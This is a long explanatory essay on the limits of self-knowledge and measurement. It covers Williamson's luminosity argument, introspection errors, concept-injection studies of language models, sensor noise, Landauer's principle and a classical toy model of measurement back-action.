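The philosopher Timothy Williamson attacked a different part of the Cartesian picture in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are. Pain and feeling cold seem the best candidates. *Disjunctive Luminosity* (Johnson 2021) describes his counterexample, in which a person feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. She attends to how cold she feels all morning and notices no change over any single millisecond.

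Divide the morning into milliseconds, and suppose for the sake of argument that feeling cold is luminous. The argument has four steps.

1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows it, because the condition is luminous and she is attending to it.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. So she feels cold at dawn, a millisecond after dawn, a millisecond after that, and so on until noon.

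But at noon she feels hot, so one of the assumptions is false. The first is part of the story, and Williamson defends the third by appeal to reliability. In one millisecond her feelings change less than she can detect, so her confidence that she feels cold hardly changes either. If she had stopped feeling cold by the next moment, that nearly equal confidence would be misplaced, and her confidence a millisecond earlier would be too unreliable to count as knowledge. He therefore rejects the second assumption and concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

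This difficulty doesn't depend on the vagueness of "cold", although it resembles the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If "cold" means any feeling below a precise point on some scale, and she can judge her feelings only to within a certain margin, she can't reliably classify a feeling just inside the boundary. Similarly, a thermometer accurate to half a degree can't reliably show whether water at 14.8 °C is below 15 °C.

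The most important reply is Selim Berker's *Luminosity Regained*, which concerns the third step. Williamson treats the feeling and the belief as if they could vary independently. But if feeling cold partly consists in being disposed to believe that one feels cold, an attentive person's belief may stop exactly when the feeling does. In that case, her belief a moment earlier was in no danger of being false. Williamson's defenders answer that confidence fades gradually even if belief stops at a definite point. Just before that point she is barely confident enough to believe that she feels cold, and just after it she is almost as confident, though she no longer feels cold.

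Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous*, thinks the dispute depends largely on the empirical question of what kind of creatures people are. That seems right, and it suggests looking at how the perceiver is built. An engineer could build a device in which the state that counts as "cold" is the same physical state as the signal "I am cold", and for that device Berker's reply would succeed. If one part registers the temperature and another classifies it, the classifier has a margin of error. Williamson also says that his argument extends to pain and to almost every other condition, since nearly all of them can begin or end gradually. The argument shows only that people sometimes fail to know their own condition near a boundary, so it gives someone freezing at dawn no reason to doubt that she feels cold.

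### How people misreport their experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the errors are much larger than this. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect at length in good conditions. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly, with some blurring towards the edges. They can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side without moving their eyes. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can tell its suit and value. People also can't settle by introspection whether an emotion such as joy consists entirely of bodily feelings, or whether thinking involves a distinct experience beyond images and inner speech.

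The Marginal Revolution blog post *We don't know our own conscious experience* (2007) lists further cases from Schwitzgebel's work. People can hear something of the shape of a room from its echoes, but know very little about what this experience is like. In the 1950s most people thought they dreamed mainly in black and white. Later surveys found that opinion had changed, and Schwitzgebel thinks the earlier opinion was mistaken.

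These cases differ in strength. Reports of dreams depend on memory, so they don't test beliefs about present experience. The playing card does, but a defender can say that the person only generalises wrongly, because whatever she looks at is clear at that moment and she concludes that everything is clear at once. Two people who disagree about joy may use words differently or have different experiences. Jackson had already used a similar defence against A. J. Ayer, who imagined being unsure which of two lines looked longer to him. Perhaps the lines look neither equal nor unequal, just as a speckled hen need not appear to have a definite number of speckles, and then there would be no fact for Ayer to get wrong.

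It is hard to explain all the disagreements in this way. In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Declan Smithies instead grants that Schwitzgebel makes a compelling case for unreliability, but denies that it does the damage Schwitzgebel claims to a broadly Cartesian theory of knowledge. One can hold, for instance, that experience gives people good evidence about itself but that they often use this evidence badly. Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that some judgements are infallible, but he regards them as banal because they make themselves true, as "I am thinking" does. The errors he describes concern the structure and general character of experience, which people care about when they ask what it is like to see or to feel joy. They don't show that someone in severe pain is likely to be mistaken about it.

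### Injected concepts in language models

Nobody has an independent record of a person's experience to compare with the person's report. Researchers can come closer to one with a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, because they can read and change its internal states. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations.

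*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in 2025, tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its own activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the representation to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word. The last condition stopped the model from working out the answer by reading its own output.

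Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Injecting concepts did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions more often. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

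Another of his experiments deliberately produced a false report. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. It normally replied that the word was an accident. When they also inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer, it tended to reply that the word was intended. Its reply apparently depended on an internal record of what it had been about to say, which the researchers had altered.

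Later studies found similar effects in models that anyone can download, but disagreed about what the effects show. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models on 821 concepts. One of the models, Qwen, detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but cannot identify it, and then make up the content. There were no false alarms, though in only 30 and 50 control trials. Results on some other controls were worse. When a concept was injected at one of the more favourable layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands.

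For smaller models, a general tendency to say yes may be the whole explanation. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections in an eight-billion-parameter model raised its preference for "yes" just as much on questions where the answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the more general criticism that, in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody changed its activations. Two models that had passed the original test often called these trials injections too. They still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when they could also answer that the text had caused the oddity. Lindsey did find that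 Claude models could report an injected concept while correctly copying the sentence they were reading, which suggests some ability to separate thoughts from text. But that is a different task, and Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model he used.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test that a model could not pass just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, where guessing would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection, though in one version of the task one model claimed an injection in 87% of such trials. The test also favoured the models, because its concepts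 were chosen from those they had done well on in calibration.

The same study shows Armstrong's distinction in a working system. One small group of components affects whether the model reports any injection, and another helps select the position it reports. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried the position. Redirecting the second group could make the model name a position where nothing had been injected.

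A model's denial that an injection occurred can also be very weak evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports a setting in which a model detected 10.8% of injections and gave no false alarms. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" from this model is excellent evidence, but a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 47%. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. So the model had failed to report some injections because of how it had learned to answer, not because it lacked information.

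Results on more ordinary kinds of self-knowledge are mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one team found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Another team found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking for a numerical rating of an internal state changes the state, much as the thermometer cooled the water. All the models in the injection studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

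Even a perfect score would not show that a model has conscious experiences, and Lindsey does not claim that it would. The register reports its contents correctly almost every time, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large. Such a rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything as its own state. Poor reports don't show that experience is absent either, since the people in Schwitzgebel's examples are conscious of what they describe badly. The incorrigible judgements that Chalmers and Gertler describe require experience, because the experience is part of the judgement. A system without experience could still report its states accurately, but only as the register does, through a process that can fail.

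## Noise and energy: the weakest signal a sensor can detect

Even an agent that read its own records without error would not know the world exactly, because every record is partly random. A signal much smaller than the sensor's own random variation, called its *noise floor*, is indistinguishable from that variation. Better engineering lowers the noise floor, but noise enters at every step between the source and the record, and some would remain even in a perfect instrument.

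### Light and heat

Light arrives in packets called photons, and those from a lamp or a star arrive at random moments. If a sensor collects N photons per exposure on average, the actual count varies by about √N. A camera pixel therefore measures brightness to about 1% when it collects 10,000 photons but only to about 10% when it collects 100, which is why photographs taken in dim light look grainy.

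Light is also a wave, and it spreads when it passes through an opening. A circular opening of diameter D turns each point of light into a small disc, and the discs of two points merge when the points are less than about 1.22 λ/D radians apart, where λ is the wavelength. For green light and a pupil 5 mm wide, this limit is about half an arcminute, or 1/130 of a degree. A telescope mirror 2.4 m wide resolves angles 480 times smaller.

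An astronomer can locate a star more precisely than the width of its blurred disc if she knows that the disc comes from a single star. She does this by averaging the positions at which its photons land. With N photons, the uncertainty in the star's position is roughly the width of the disc divided by √N, so 10,000 photons locate the star to about a hundredth of that width.

Most instruments turn the incoming signal into an electrical one, and then heat adds noise. The charges in a conductor are always in thermal motion, which produces a fluctuating voltage of typical size

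V = √(4kTRΔf).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K), T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and Δf the range of frequencies the instrument lets through. For a 1 MΩ resistor at 300 K and a range of 10 kHz, V is about 13 microvolts. Cooling the resistor with liquid nitrogen halves V. Narrowing the range to 100 Hz divides V by ten, but the instrument can no longer follow changes that take much less than a hundredth of a second.

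Heat also makes the temperature of a small object fluctuate. The thermometer from the cup of hot water, with a heat capacity of 5 J/K, would vary by less than a billionth of a degree in a large bath at the same temperature. A cubic micrometre of water, about the volume of a bacterium, would vary by about 0.0006 degrees, a million times as much.

### A cell that counts molecules

Noise of this kind matters most to very small sensors. In *Physics of Chemoreception*, Berg and Purcell (1977) worked out how accurately a single cell can measure the concentration of a chemical in the water around it. *Know the Single-Receptor Sensing Limit?* (Aquino, Wingreen and Endres, 2015) gives a short derivation, which starts with a sphere of radius a that counts the molecules inside it and lets them enter and leave freely.

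1. At concentration c, a sphere of volume V contains cV molecules on average. The molecules move independently, so the count varies by √(cV), and a single count gives c with a relative error of 1/√(cV).
2. A new count adds independent information only after other molecules have replaced the ones inside. If the molecules diffuse with diffusion constant D, this takes a time of about a²/D.
3. In a time T the sphere can therefore make about DT/a² independent counts, and averaging them divides the squared error by this number.
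4. V is proportional to a³, so without the numerical factors the relative error is

δc/c ≈ 1/√(DacT).

For example, a cell of radius 1 micrometre might measure a small molecule with D = 1,000 square micrometres per second at a concentration of 1 nanomolar (about 0.6 molecules per cubic micrometre). The cell's volume contains only two or three of these molecules at any moment, so a single count is off by about 63%. But diffusion replaces them every millisecond. Over one second, DacT is about 600, so the error is about 4%.

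This 4% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With the exact factors that Aquino and colleagues give, the error for this sphere is 1.8%. A sphere that absorbs every molecule that hits it has a smaller error, 1.2%, because it never counts the same molecule twice.

A cell needs few receptors to come near this limit. Berg and Purcell calculated that about 3,100 receptors, spread over less than a thousandth of the cell's surface, would collect half as many molecules as a completely absorbing surface. So few are enough because a molecule that touches the cell usually touches it many more times before it drifts away, which gives it many chances to hit a receptor. A bacterium gains little by stirring the water, because a useful gain would require moving its appendages at about a millimetre per second, faster than any bacterium can.

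### How close bacteria come to the limit

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by alternating straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the run tends to last longer. Berg and Purcell concluded that the bacterium senses almost as well as a cell of the best possible design could, and biophysicists accepted this for nearly fifty years.

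Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*. They tracked swimming cells, and in other cells they used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of an enzyme that carries the signal from the receptors towards the motors. From these data they calculated how well an ideal observer could infer the change in concentration from the arriving molecules, and how well from the enzyme's activity alone. In shallow gradients the enzyme's activity contained only about 1% of the available information. The figure rose to about 10% in steep gradients, mainly because the physical limit levels off there.

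The cell's own chemistry causes most of this loss. The enzyme's activity drifts up and down over about nine seconds, but the signal changes in just over a second as the cell turns. The cell can't average out noise that changes more slowly than the signal.

Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must detect the gradient reliably within a single run. Mattingly and colleagues point out that a cell can make many poor decisions and still climb on average. In their simulations, cells climbed a gradient with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.15, although Berg and Purcell's argument required a ratio above 5. They also think an earlier study overestimated how close the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes to the limit, because the study assumed that an ideal cell averages for only 0.1 seconds instead of 0.45.

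In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) accepts that the cells use little of the information but doubts that this makes them poor navigators. *E. coli* never estimates which way the gradient points. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and in his model of shallow gradients these errors average out. A slime-mould amoeba, by contrast, compares concentrations across its body and chooses a direction, so noise sends it the wrong way.

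But in simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, ideal cells climbed much faster than realistic ones. The two results may be compatible, because Endres shows that noise does little harm when the cell's response to the gradient stays fixed, while a cell with less noise could respond more strongly. Either way, the bacterium still finds food even though it is far from the physical limit.

### Whether people can see a single photon

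According to *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, the American physiologist Selig Hecht and two colleagues found in 1942 that a single photon reliably triggers a rod, one of the eye's cells for night vision, and that people reliably notice a flash when their rods absorb five to seven photons. This left open whether a person can ever notice a single photon. Ordinary light sources can't settle the question because some of their flashes will contain two or more photons, however dim the source.

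In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that produces photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon of the pair, so the researchers knew the other was on its way to the subject's eye. Each trial had two short intervals, and the subject had to say which one contained the light. Three young men completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 passed the check for exactly one photon.

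The subjects chose correctly in 51.6% of the single-photon trials, where guessing would give 50%. The probability of doing at least this well by chance was 0.0545, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, and the probability of doing that well by chance was 0.001.

Even a perfect observer would score little better than chance in this experiment. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. Someone who recognised all of those signals and guessed in the other trials would be right 53% of the time. The measured 51.6% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so it isn't clearly different from either 53% or the 50% expected from guessing alone. The evidence for single-photon vision therefore comes mainly from the high-confidence answers.

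Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues report in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024) that they repeated the experiment with more trials and their subjects did no better than chance, though they had not yet published the data. Their proposed explanation draws on recordings from primate retinas, which suggest that the pathway people use for dim flashes passes on a signal only when at least two photons arrive close together within a pool of about 2,000 rods, and discards a lone photon along with the noise.

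Oddly, this explanation predicts that observers can tell which of two dim flashes is brighter from a difference smaller than the amount of light they need to notice a flash in complete darkness. All five observers showed this pattern, and on the brightness task they came close to the limit that photon noise sets.

Ignoring single photons would help the eye avoid false signals, because rhodopsin, the pigment in the rods, sometimes activates without light. Vanderleek (2025), in *One photon in a sea of darkness*, reports that this happens to a given molecule only about once in a thousand years, but the eye contains so many molecules that it happens a few tens of times a second. On present evidence, a rod can detect a single photon, but it is doubtful that a person can. The physicist Wolfgang Löffler, whose group at Leiden was preparing a new test, told Vanderleek that he did not know how it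 would come out.

### Why later processing cannot restore what is lost

If the retina discards a photon's signal, nothing further along the optic nerve can recover it. This follows from a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be a quantity in the world, Y the record that a sensor makes of it, and Z anything that an agent computes from Y. Provided that Z depends on X only through Y,

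I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

I stands for *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To prove the theorem, add up what Y and Z together reveal about X in two different orders:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The bar means "given". Someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

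For example, suppose a camera is so far from a number plate that a 3 and an 8 produce exactly the same pixels. No program can tell from the picture which digit it was. A program that knows which plates exist may still guess well, but that knowledge doesn't come from the picture. Such knowledge can be as useful as a measurement. Aquino and colleagues show that when a cell already has an estimate as accurate as its new one, combining them halves the squared error.

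Processing can still be useful despite the theorem. A stage that amplifies a signal protects it from noise that enters later. A threshold such as the retina's can also help if the brain would otherwise have to add up the noise of thousands of rods. According to Kilpeläinen and colleagues, the reduction in noise in the retina almost makes up for the lost photons.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon found how much information a noisy reading can carry. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power, the maximum is

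½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits per reading.

An SNR of 100 gives 3.3 bits of information, enough to distinguish about ten levels. Averaging a hundred readings of the same quantity, each with independent noise, raises the SNR to 10,000 but only doubles the information, to 6.6 bits.

At an SNR of 0.01, far below the usual noise floor, a reading still carries about 0.007 bits. So no signal is too weak to detect if it lasts long enough for the sensor to average. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that *E. coli* obtains about 0.01 bits of information per second in a centimetre-long gradient.

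### What a bit costs in energy

Averaging takes energy because it requires memory. Aquino and colleagues explain that a molecule can bind to a receptor without the cell using any net energy. But to average over time, the cell has to use energy to keep a record of earlier events and overwrite it as new ones arrive.

Physicists found the connection between information and energy through *Maxwell's demon*, an imaginary being that sorts molecules and so seems to get work from heat without using any energy of its own. In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard simplified the thought experiment to an engine with one molecule.

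1. A box at temperature T contains a single gas molecule.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by pushing the partition away, lifts the weight until it has the whole box to itself.
4. Heat flows in from the surroundings to replace the energy, and the box is as it was at the start.

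One molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure kT/v. Integrating this pressure as the volume grows from half the box to the whole box gives kT ln 2 of work. With one bit of information, whether the molecule was on the left or the right, heat has apparently been turned into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit of memory must release heat. Erasing puts the memory into a standard state whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, and the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The heat released is therefore at least kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied this to the demon, which has to remember which half the molecule was in. To repeat the cycle indefinitely, the demon must clear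 that memory, which takes at least as much energy as it gained.

Experimenters could not test the bound until half a century later. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a memory made of one microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. When they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the bound without measuring such tiny amounts of heat directly. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the tests to nanomagnets, which are more like the parts of a real computer.

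Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge across a resistor erased no information and dissipated much less energy than kT ln 2.

### Does measuring or erasing carry the cost?

Szilard thought that the demon used energy when it measured. The French physicist Léon Brillouin argued for this in 1951 with a model in which the demon needs light to see the molecule. Bennett replied with a model in which measuring needs no energy and only erasing uses it.

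Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that the answer depends on how the memory is built. Let H be the uncertainty about the result before the measurement, I the information that the result gives about the object (both in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2), and ΔF the average change in the memory's free energy when it stores the result. Then

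- work to measure ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I)
- work to erase ≥ kTH − ΔF
- work to measure and erase ≥ kTI.

ΔF cancels in the sum, so changing the memory can move required energy from one step to the other but can't lower the total below kTI.

One example is a memory made of one particle in a box with two compartments, the larger taking up four fifths of the box. A particle in the larger compartment means 0, which is the standard state. To record a 1, the demon squeezes the particle into a space a quarter as large, which takes kT ln 4 of work. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measuring takes kT ln 2 on average. Erasing takes no net work, because the work of pushing the particle back into the larger compartment equals the work the demon gains when it first moves the partition to the middle. With equal compartments, measuring takes no work and erasing takes kT ln 2, as Bennett said.

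The 2025 review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* reports an experiment with an asymmetric memory in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of energy. This doesn't break the second law, because the measurement requires the remaining energy.

The remaining dispute is partly about words. *Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (2025) treats writing a result into a memory as a reset to a chosen state, so it attributes to measurement the energy use that most physicists attribute to erasure. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) makes the more substantial objection that Bennett assumed measurement merely copies existing values. If that assumption is wrong, as it may be for quantum objects, then a model in which copying takes no energy doesn't show that measurement takes none. But a sensor that works for long with a limited memory has to both measure and erase, so its total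 energy use matters more than how it is divided between the two steps.

A predictable record takes less energy to erase. *Landauer cost in a continuous vacuum/no-vacuum measurement* (2025) calculates this energy for a detector that usually registers nothing. If the detector clicks in 1% of its time slots, each slot contains only about 0.08 bits of information. Compressing the record before erasing it then lowers the minimum heat per slot to about a twelfth of kT ln 2.

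Real sensors use far more energy than the minimum. A single photon of visible light has an energy of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, some 140 times Landauer's bound. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated from measurements in the blowfly's eye that passing one bit across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or roughly 300,000 times the bound. The electrical signals within the cells use at least a hundred times more energy per bit than the synapse.

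Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and has a rated peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. That is 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation, about 120 million times the bound for one bit. Each operation handles many bits, so the gap per bit is smaller, but a chip ten times as efficient would still be far above the limit. Neurons and chips have to work fast and keep their signals well above thermal noise, whereas the experiments reached the bound only by erasing very slowly.

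### What more time, size or energy can buy

| Limit | More time | Greater size | More energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | Error falls as 1/√time | Error falls as 1/diameter of the opening | Brighter light reduces the error |
| Diffraction | Blur stays, but the position of a single point becomes more exact | Blur falls as 1/diameter | Shorter wavelengths, with more energetic photons, reduce the blur |
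| Thermal noise in a resistor | Averaging reduces it as 1/√time | No direct effect | Cooling reduces it as √temperature |
| Counting molecules | Error falls as 1/√time | Error falls as 1/√radius | Pays for the averaging |
| Cost of erasing | Slower erasure approaches the bound | No effect | Cooling lowers the bound, but the refrigerator uses up the saving |

Cooling doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into the warm room. Even an ideal refrigerator needs enough work to bring the total back to kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature.

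Time is usually the easiest of the three to spare, but halving an error by averaging takes four times as long, and the quantity being measured has to stay the same throughout. An astronomer can watch a steady star for hours, while *E. coli* has about a second before its direction changes. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same in every reading, such as that of a badly calibrated scale. More light gives a sharper picture sooner, but it disturbs the object more, and in quantum mechanics no design can remove this back-action entirely.

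## Disturbance: how measuring changes the thing measured

Physicists call the change a measurement causes in the thing measured *back-action*. The thermometer's cooling of the water is an example, and the person could correct for it because she knew the thermometer's starting temperature. A small classical model shows when an observer can make such a correction, and how much the observer can learn when it can't.

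### A sensor with three positions

Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, treat both the object and the sensor as classical particles, each with a position and a momentum (mass times velocity). They call the model nomic toy theory ("nomic" means law-like), because it derives what an observer can know from the laws that govern its interactions. Write q and p for the object's position and momentum, and Q and P for the sensor's. When the sensor measures the object's position,

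- the sensor's position changes from Q to Q + q,
- the object's momentum changes from p to p − P,
- q and P stay as they were.

The model also works if each variable can only be 0, 1 or 2, with 0 following 2 as 1 follows 12 on a clock.

Suppose that the object is at position 2 with momentum 1, and that the sensor starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum. The sensor moves to 0 + 2 = 2, so the record correctly gives the object's position. What happens to the object's momentum depends on the sensor's:

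| Sensor's momentum | Record | Object's momentum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The record is the same in every row, while the object's momentum may now have any value. Someone who knew that the object's momentum was 1 before the measurement no longer knows what it is. But if she also knew that the sensor's momentum was 2, she can subtract 2 from the object's old momentum to get the new one, or add 2 to the object's momentum to undo the change.

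The reading depends on the sensor's starting position. If the sensor could have started anywhere, a final position of 2 would be compatible with every position of the object.

In ordinary mechanics, where the variables are continuous, the kick comes from the energy of the interaction. To let the object's position move the sensor, this energy has to depend on both particles, and the simplest suitable form is H = qP. Hamilton's equations, which give the motion of any classical system from its energy, then yield

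dQ/dt = ∂H/∂P = q and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q = −P.

After one unit of time, Q has increased by q and p has decreased by P. The same term in the energy produces both the reading and the kick, so an engineer can't remove the kick and keep the reading. She can only try to make P small or find out its value.

### Two measurements in a row

An observer might try to learn everything about the object by measuring its momentum with sensor A and then its position with sensor B. The momentum measurement increases A's position by the object's momentum and the object's position by A's momentum.

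Let the object again start at position 2 with momentum 1. Both sensors start at position 0. A has momentum 2 and B has momentum 1, but the observer doesn't know this.

| Time | Object's position | Object's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Before both measurements | 2 | 1 |
| Between them | 1 | 1 |
| After both | 1 | 0 |

A and B both record 1. Together, these records give the object's exact state between the two measurements, but not its state at the start, because A moved it, or at the end, because B changed its momentum. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that quantum mechanics likewise lets an observer know both position and momentum for a moment between two measurements.

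The observer cannot remove the uncertainty by measuring A's momentum beforehand with another sensor, C, because this shifts A's position by C's unknown momentum. A then no longer starts at a known position, so its record of the object's momentum becomes useless. Measuring C's momentum first would require yet another sensor, which would have the same problem.

In this version of the model, the observer reads its sensors' positions but never their momenta. Fankhauser and colleagues expected that an observer with direct access to its whole physical state could escape the limit. This seems to hold in the example, where the sensors' momenta are still 2 and 1 after the measurements. An observer that can read them can work out the object's first and last states.

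### What different observers can learn

Gonda and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on the kind of learning. They separated three things that the earlier version had partly conflated.

The *record variable* (called the manifest variable in the paper) is the part of the observer's final physical state that the observer can read. It may be the whole state or half of its variables, such as all the positions and none of the momenta. The *ready state* is what is fixed about the sensor before it interacts with the object, which may be none, half or all of the sensor's variables. The model assumes that the observer already knows the interaction and the ready state.

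*Retrodiction* means inferring the object's state before the interaction, and *prediction* means inferring its state just afterwards. An observer learns something *repeatably* if the measurement reveals a property the object already had and leaves that property unchanged, so repeating the measurement would give the same result.

The table gives the most each observer can learn about an object it knows nothing about beforehand. An observer that can read none of its own state learns nothing in any case, so the table leaves it out.

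| What the observer can read | What the ready state fixes | About the past | About the future | Repeatably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its state | Nothing | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half its state | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half its state | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Its whole state | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its whole state | Half | Everything | Everything | Half |
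| Its whole state | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

An observer can learn at most half of an object's variables, and only certain combinations of them. For a single particle, it can learn the position, the momentum or a sum of the two, but only one of these. For a pair of particles, it can learn both the distance between them and their total momentum.

An observer that reads only half its own state can learn everything about an object only if the observer is big enough. An observer made of two particles can store the object's position in the position of one particle and the object's momentum in the position of the other. If both particles start at rest at position 0, they don't kick the object at all.

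### Why reading one's whole state is not enough

In the fifth row of the table, the observer can know everything about the object's past and future, but it can learn only half of the object's variables repeatably. For example, an observer that reads the momenta of the two sensors knows that the object went from position 2 and momentum 1 to position 1 and momentum 0. Someone who then repeated the procedure would find the object in the new state, not the old one.

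The general proof uses the *Poisson bracket*, a number that classical mechanics assigns to a pair of variables. For a particle's position q and momentum p, the bracket {q, p} is 1 and {p, q} is −1. Two variables are *compatible* if their bracket is 0, as it is for variables of different particles. In the model, as in classical mechanics generally, motion never changes a bracket.

Suppose an observer could repeatably learn both the position q and the momentum p of a particle, using a sensor whose ready state fixes only half of the sensor's variables, such as its positions.

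1. The measurement is repeatable, so the object's position afterwards is q plus, at most, a shift u that depends only on the sensor's fixed variables. If it depended on a variable that is not fixed, the position would have changed by an unknown amount.
2. Somewhere the sensor holds a record of p. This record has the form p + w, where w also depends only on fixed variables, because otherwise the observer couldn't infer p from it.
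3. The object's position and the sensor's record now belong to different systems, so their bracket is 0.
4. The motion hasn't changed the bracket, so calculating it from the starting variables must also give 0. This requires {q + u, p + w} = {q, p} + {u, w} = 1 + {u, w} = 0.
5. The fixed variables are compatible with one another, so {u, w} = 0. The equation then becomes 1 = 0, which is impossible.

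The proof doesn't depend on which parts of the sensor the observer can read, so reading more of them doesn't help. Fixing the ready state completely would help, because u could then be a sensor's momentum and w its position, and their bracket of −1 would cancel the 1.

For an observer that can read its whole own state, the limit restricts what a measurement can leave undisturbed, but the observer can still know what it has disturbed and by how much. An observer that can read only half its own state is more seriously limited, because it can't recover even the past values of the other half of the object's variables.

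### Why the future is harder than the past

An observer that has no fixed ready state but can read its whole state can learn everything about an object's past and nothing about its future. To learn the past, it only has to swap states with the object. The sensor then holds the object's old position and momentum, and the object has whatever state the sensor was in before.

Counting the possible states shows why prediction fails. With three positions and three momenta, the object and the sensor have nine possible states each, and 81 joint states. The motion is reversible, so the 81 starting states lead to 81 different final states, which must be all of them. Every final state of the sensor therefore occurs with every final state of the object, and reading the sensor rules out no state of the object. The same argument applies in any theory with reversible laws. If the sensor's starting position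 is fixed, only 27 joint states are possible at the start and 27 at the end, so the sensor and the object can be correlated.

Gonda and colleagues explain the difference by comparing prediction to broadcasting. To predict a property, the observer needs it in both the object and the record at once. Retrodiction requires only the copy in the record, so the measurement may destroy the original.

Back-action can even help with prediction. In the example, unknown momenta kicked the object but remained in the sensors, so an observer that could read them knew where the object ended up. But with a half-fixed ready state, an observer may know exactly which state it has produced and still be unable to produce a particular state on demand.

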